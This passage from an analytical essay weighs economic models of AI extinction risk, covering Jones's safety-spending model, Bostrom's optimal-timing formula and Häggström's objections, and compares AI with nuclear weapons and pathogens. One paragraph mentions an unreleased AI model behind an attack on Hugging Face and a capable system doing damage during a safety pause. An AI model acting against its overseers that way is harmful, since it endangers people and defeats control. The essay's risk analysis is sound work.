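Jones therefore has to assume an answer. In the model's main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone after ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. The model gives no weight to future generations. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but it was zero in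 a third of the simulations because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

These figures look much too high. Spending 15.8 per cent for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model measures the value of a life in years of income but the cost in decades of income. Correcting for this makes the best amount to spend zero in the main case. The simulations have the same problem.

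The simpler argument from the value of life still holds. Spending 1 per cent of output a year for a decade would cost each American about $8,500, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. People who put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent could easily believe that it would, but those who put it at 0.4 per cent would have to believe that the spending could remove a fifth of the risk. Neither calculation counts future generations or people in other countries, who would also be protected.

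Jones told Stanford's business school in an interview that the right amount to spend on AI safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). He put 1 per cent of American output at more than $310 billion a year, over a third of what companies currently spend on data centres. He has suggested paying for safety research with a tax on AI chips.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

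Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today may have good reason to accept a high risk from AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now living will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. He therefore compares building superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

His first test is very simple. People alive today have about 40 more years on average. A superintelligence might cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

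(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If AI raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent, so the result depends much more on a cure for ageing than on growth.

Bostrom regards this test as incomplete, since it offers a choice only between launching now and never launching. People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting has a cost, because some people die before they can benefit. Bostrom's formula for the best wait is

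t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

Here p is the risk from launching today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub>, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting has no net benefit. The table gives some results.

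| Risk from launching today | Safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits tend to occur when safety progress is moderate, because rapid progress makes the system safe soon and very slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the risk is extremely high. Under the formula, launching immediately can still be the better choice despite a 50% chance of killing everyone.

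The formula also exaggerates how much people lose from a short wait. Setting m<sub>0</sub> at 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but the actual rate is about 0.8 per cent (170,000 deaths a day). Most people now alive will die decades from now, so they lose little if the launch comes a few years later. At the actual death rate, a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year justifies a wait of about ten years, compared with eight months in the table.

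Bostrom finds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait before launch, because most of the extra 1,400 years lie far ahead. A better quality of life after launch shortens it. Waits also become longer if people value their first extra decades more than their last. Few people, for example, would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

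His most important refinement divides the wait into the time before anyone can build a superintelligence and a pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it and use it to help them, and to slow as the easy problems run out. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years, or as he puts it, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the system, people should launch soon if it keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance.

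This plan assumes that an unreleased system is fairly safe. But the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was still unreleased. A much more capable system might do its worst damage during the pause meant for making it safe. If so, earlier safety work on weaker systems would be more valuable than Bostrom's model allows, and there would be less reason to rush towards the capability.

Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy. He warns that a pause could come too early, push research into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks that lead is currently no more than a few months.

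### Future people, consent and who gains

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work had stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom says he has left them out and may analyse their interests later. He has since replied to critics that he does not consider counting only living people the correct view of ethics as a whole, but thinks it worth working out what each serious moral view implies.

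Counting future people changes the result a great deal. Suppose humanity would otherwise continue at its present size for another 10,000 years, and AI would neither lengthen nor improve those future lives. Adding 10,000 years of life per living person to both sides of Bostrom's test lowers the threshold from 97 per cent to about 12 per cent. Adding a million years lowers it to 0.14 per cent. If AI would also improve future lives, it would take a higher risk to justify never using it, but future people would lose very little if the present generation took an extra century to make it safe.

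Häggström also doubts that living people want what the calculation assumes. If someone asked ordinary people what risk of universal death they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he thinks most would respond with an expletive rather than answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent. Many people want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue. Bostrom replies that old people who want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people who want an earlier one for their parents' sake roughly balance out. That may be true of love within families, but no opposing wish balances the wish for humanity to survive.

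Another difficulty is that Bostrom, in a footnote, allows the risk to mean either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of people who die. On the second reading, people should agree to a launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of them and let the rest live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Critics have pointed out that almost everyone would call this monstrous. A gamble in which everybody faces the same odds is fairer than a plan that sacrifices most people for a few, but a test that only adds up years of life gives both the same result.

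The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, however good the odds. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds a superintelligence. He complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. Requiring consent would not make a bad gamble good, but it would stop a few people who are unusually willing to take risks from choosing for everyone else, which is the danger that Growiec and Prettner describe.

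The benefits also might not reach everyone. Suppose only one person in ten received the treatments and lived for 1,400 years, while the others still had 40. Average life expectancy would be 176 years, and Bostrom's test would justify a risk of up to 77 per cent. But for nine people out of ten, any risk would be a pure loss. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, which is true only if the treatments reach them. He acknowledges that the leading country and the developers might gain more than others, but leaves that question aside. Some critics also fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, which would count as a success in a calculation based on years of life.

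The most damaging objection to both Jones and Bostrom is that people might get the benefits without the risk, because ordinary medical research, or AI designed only for medicine, might also extend lives. In Jones's second model with a γ of 2, the acceptable risk is 29 per cent if only the dangerous AI can halve the death rate. If safer methods would halve it anyway, the dangerous AI adds only faster growth, and the acceptable risk falls to about 4 per cent.

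Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a much longer wait. If age-related decline fell by 90 per cent within five years, for example, he thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time. But he doubts that weaker AI will cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long trials and take years to reach most of the world. He is probably right about the next few years. His doubt is much less persuasive over several decades, which is how long most people alive today could wait.

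### Would the same sums favour nuclear weapons or pathogens?

The table applies Jones's condition to other technologies, using Ord's risk estimates spread evenly over a century. With v at 6, a technology is worth using only if it raises consumption each year by at least six times its yearly risk of extinction. Ord's estimates include the risk of permanent ruin as well as extinction, so the table slightly overstates the growth needed.

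| Technology | Ord's risk per century | Risk per year | Yearly growth needed to offset it | Does the technology bring growth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% | Little so far, perhaps a great deal later |
| Engineered pathogens | 1 in 30 | 0.03% | 0.2% | None from weapons; some from related research |
| Nuclear weapons | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.006% | None |

Nuclear weapons would require the least growth to justify their extinction risk, but they produce none, so growth can't justify any risk from them. They cost money to build and maintain, and unlike nuclear power stations, they generate nothing that people can consume.

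Defenders of nuclear weapons argue instead that fear of nuclear war prevents other wars. That benefit can be measured in lives saved and compared directly with the risk. Ord's estimate implies about 80,000 expected deaths a year from extinction alone. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 4 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, which adds at least 400,000 a year. The Second World War killed some 70 million people, so if nuclear weapons prevented one war of that size every century, they would save about 700,000 lives a year, more than the expected deaths. With the nuclear specialists' estimate of 8 per cent, the expected deaths would exceed the lives saved. Nobody knows how many wars the weapons have prevented, and smaller arsenals might prevent as many at less risk. Counting future generations would also make the risk outweigh the benefit, because a conventional war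 would not end humanity.

Releasing an engineered pathogen has no benefit to weigh against the risk. Research on diseases saves millions of lives, but nearly all of it can go ahead without making a pathogen more dangerous, so the only benefit to count for a dangerous experiment is the extra lives it would save. The same reasoning supports the decision to give up work on mirror bacteria.

AI is harder to judge because, as Michael Nielsen argued, its benefits and dangers may come from the same ability. If they can't be separated, the case for accepting some risk is much stronger for AI than for weapons. But if existing models and specialised tools can provide most of the benefits, then building the most dangerous systems can be justified only by the additional benefits they would bring, as with a dangerous experiment.

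The risk also depends on how many people have access to advanced AI. Jones told Gilson that the world might control the technology through international agreements, as it has controlled nuclear weapons, but wondered what would happen "if eight billion people had access to the red button". In his formula, each additional person who could misuse a system would raise d. The growth from AI would have to rise just as fast to justify the danger, and there is no reason to expect that it would.
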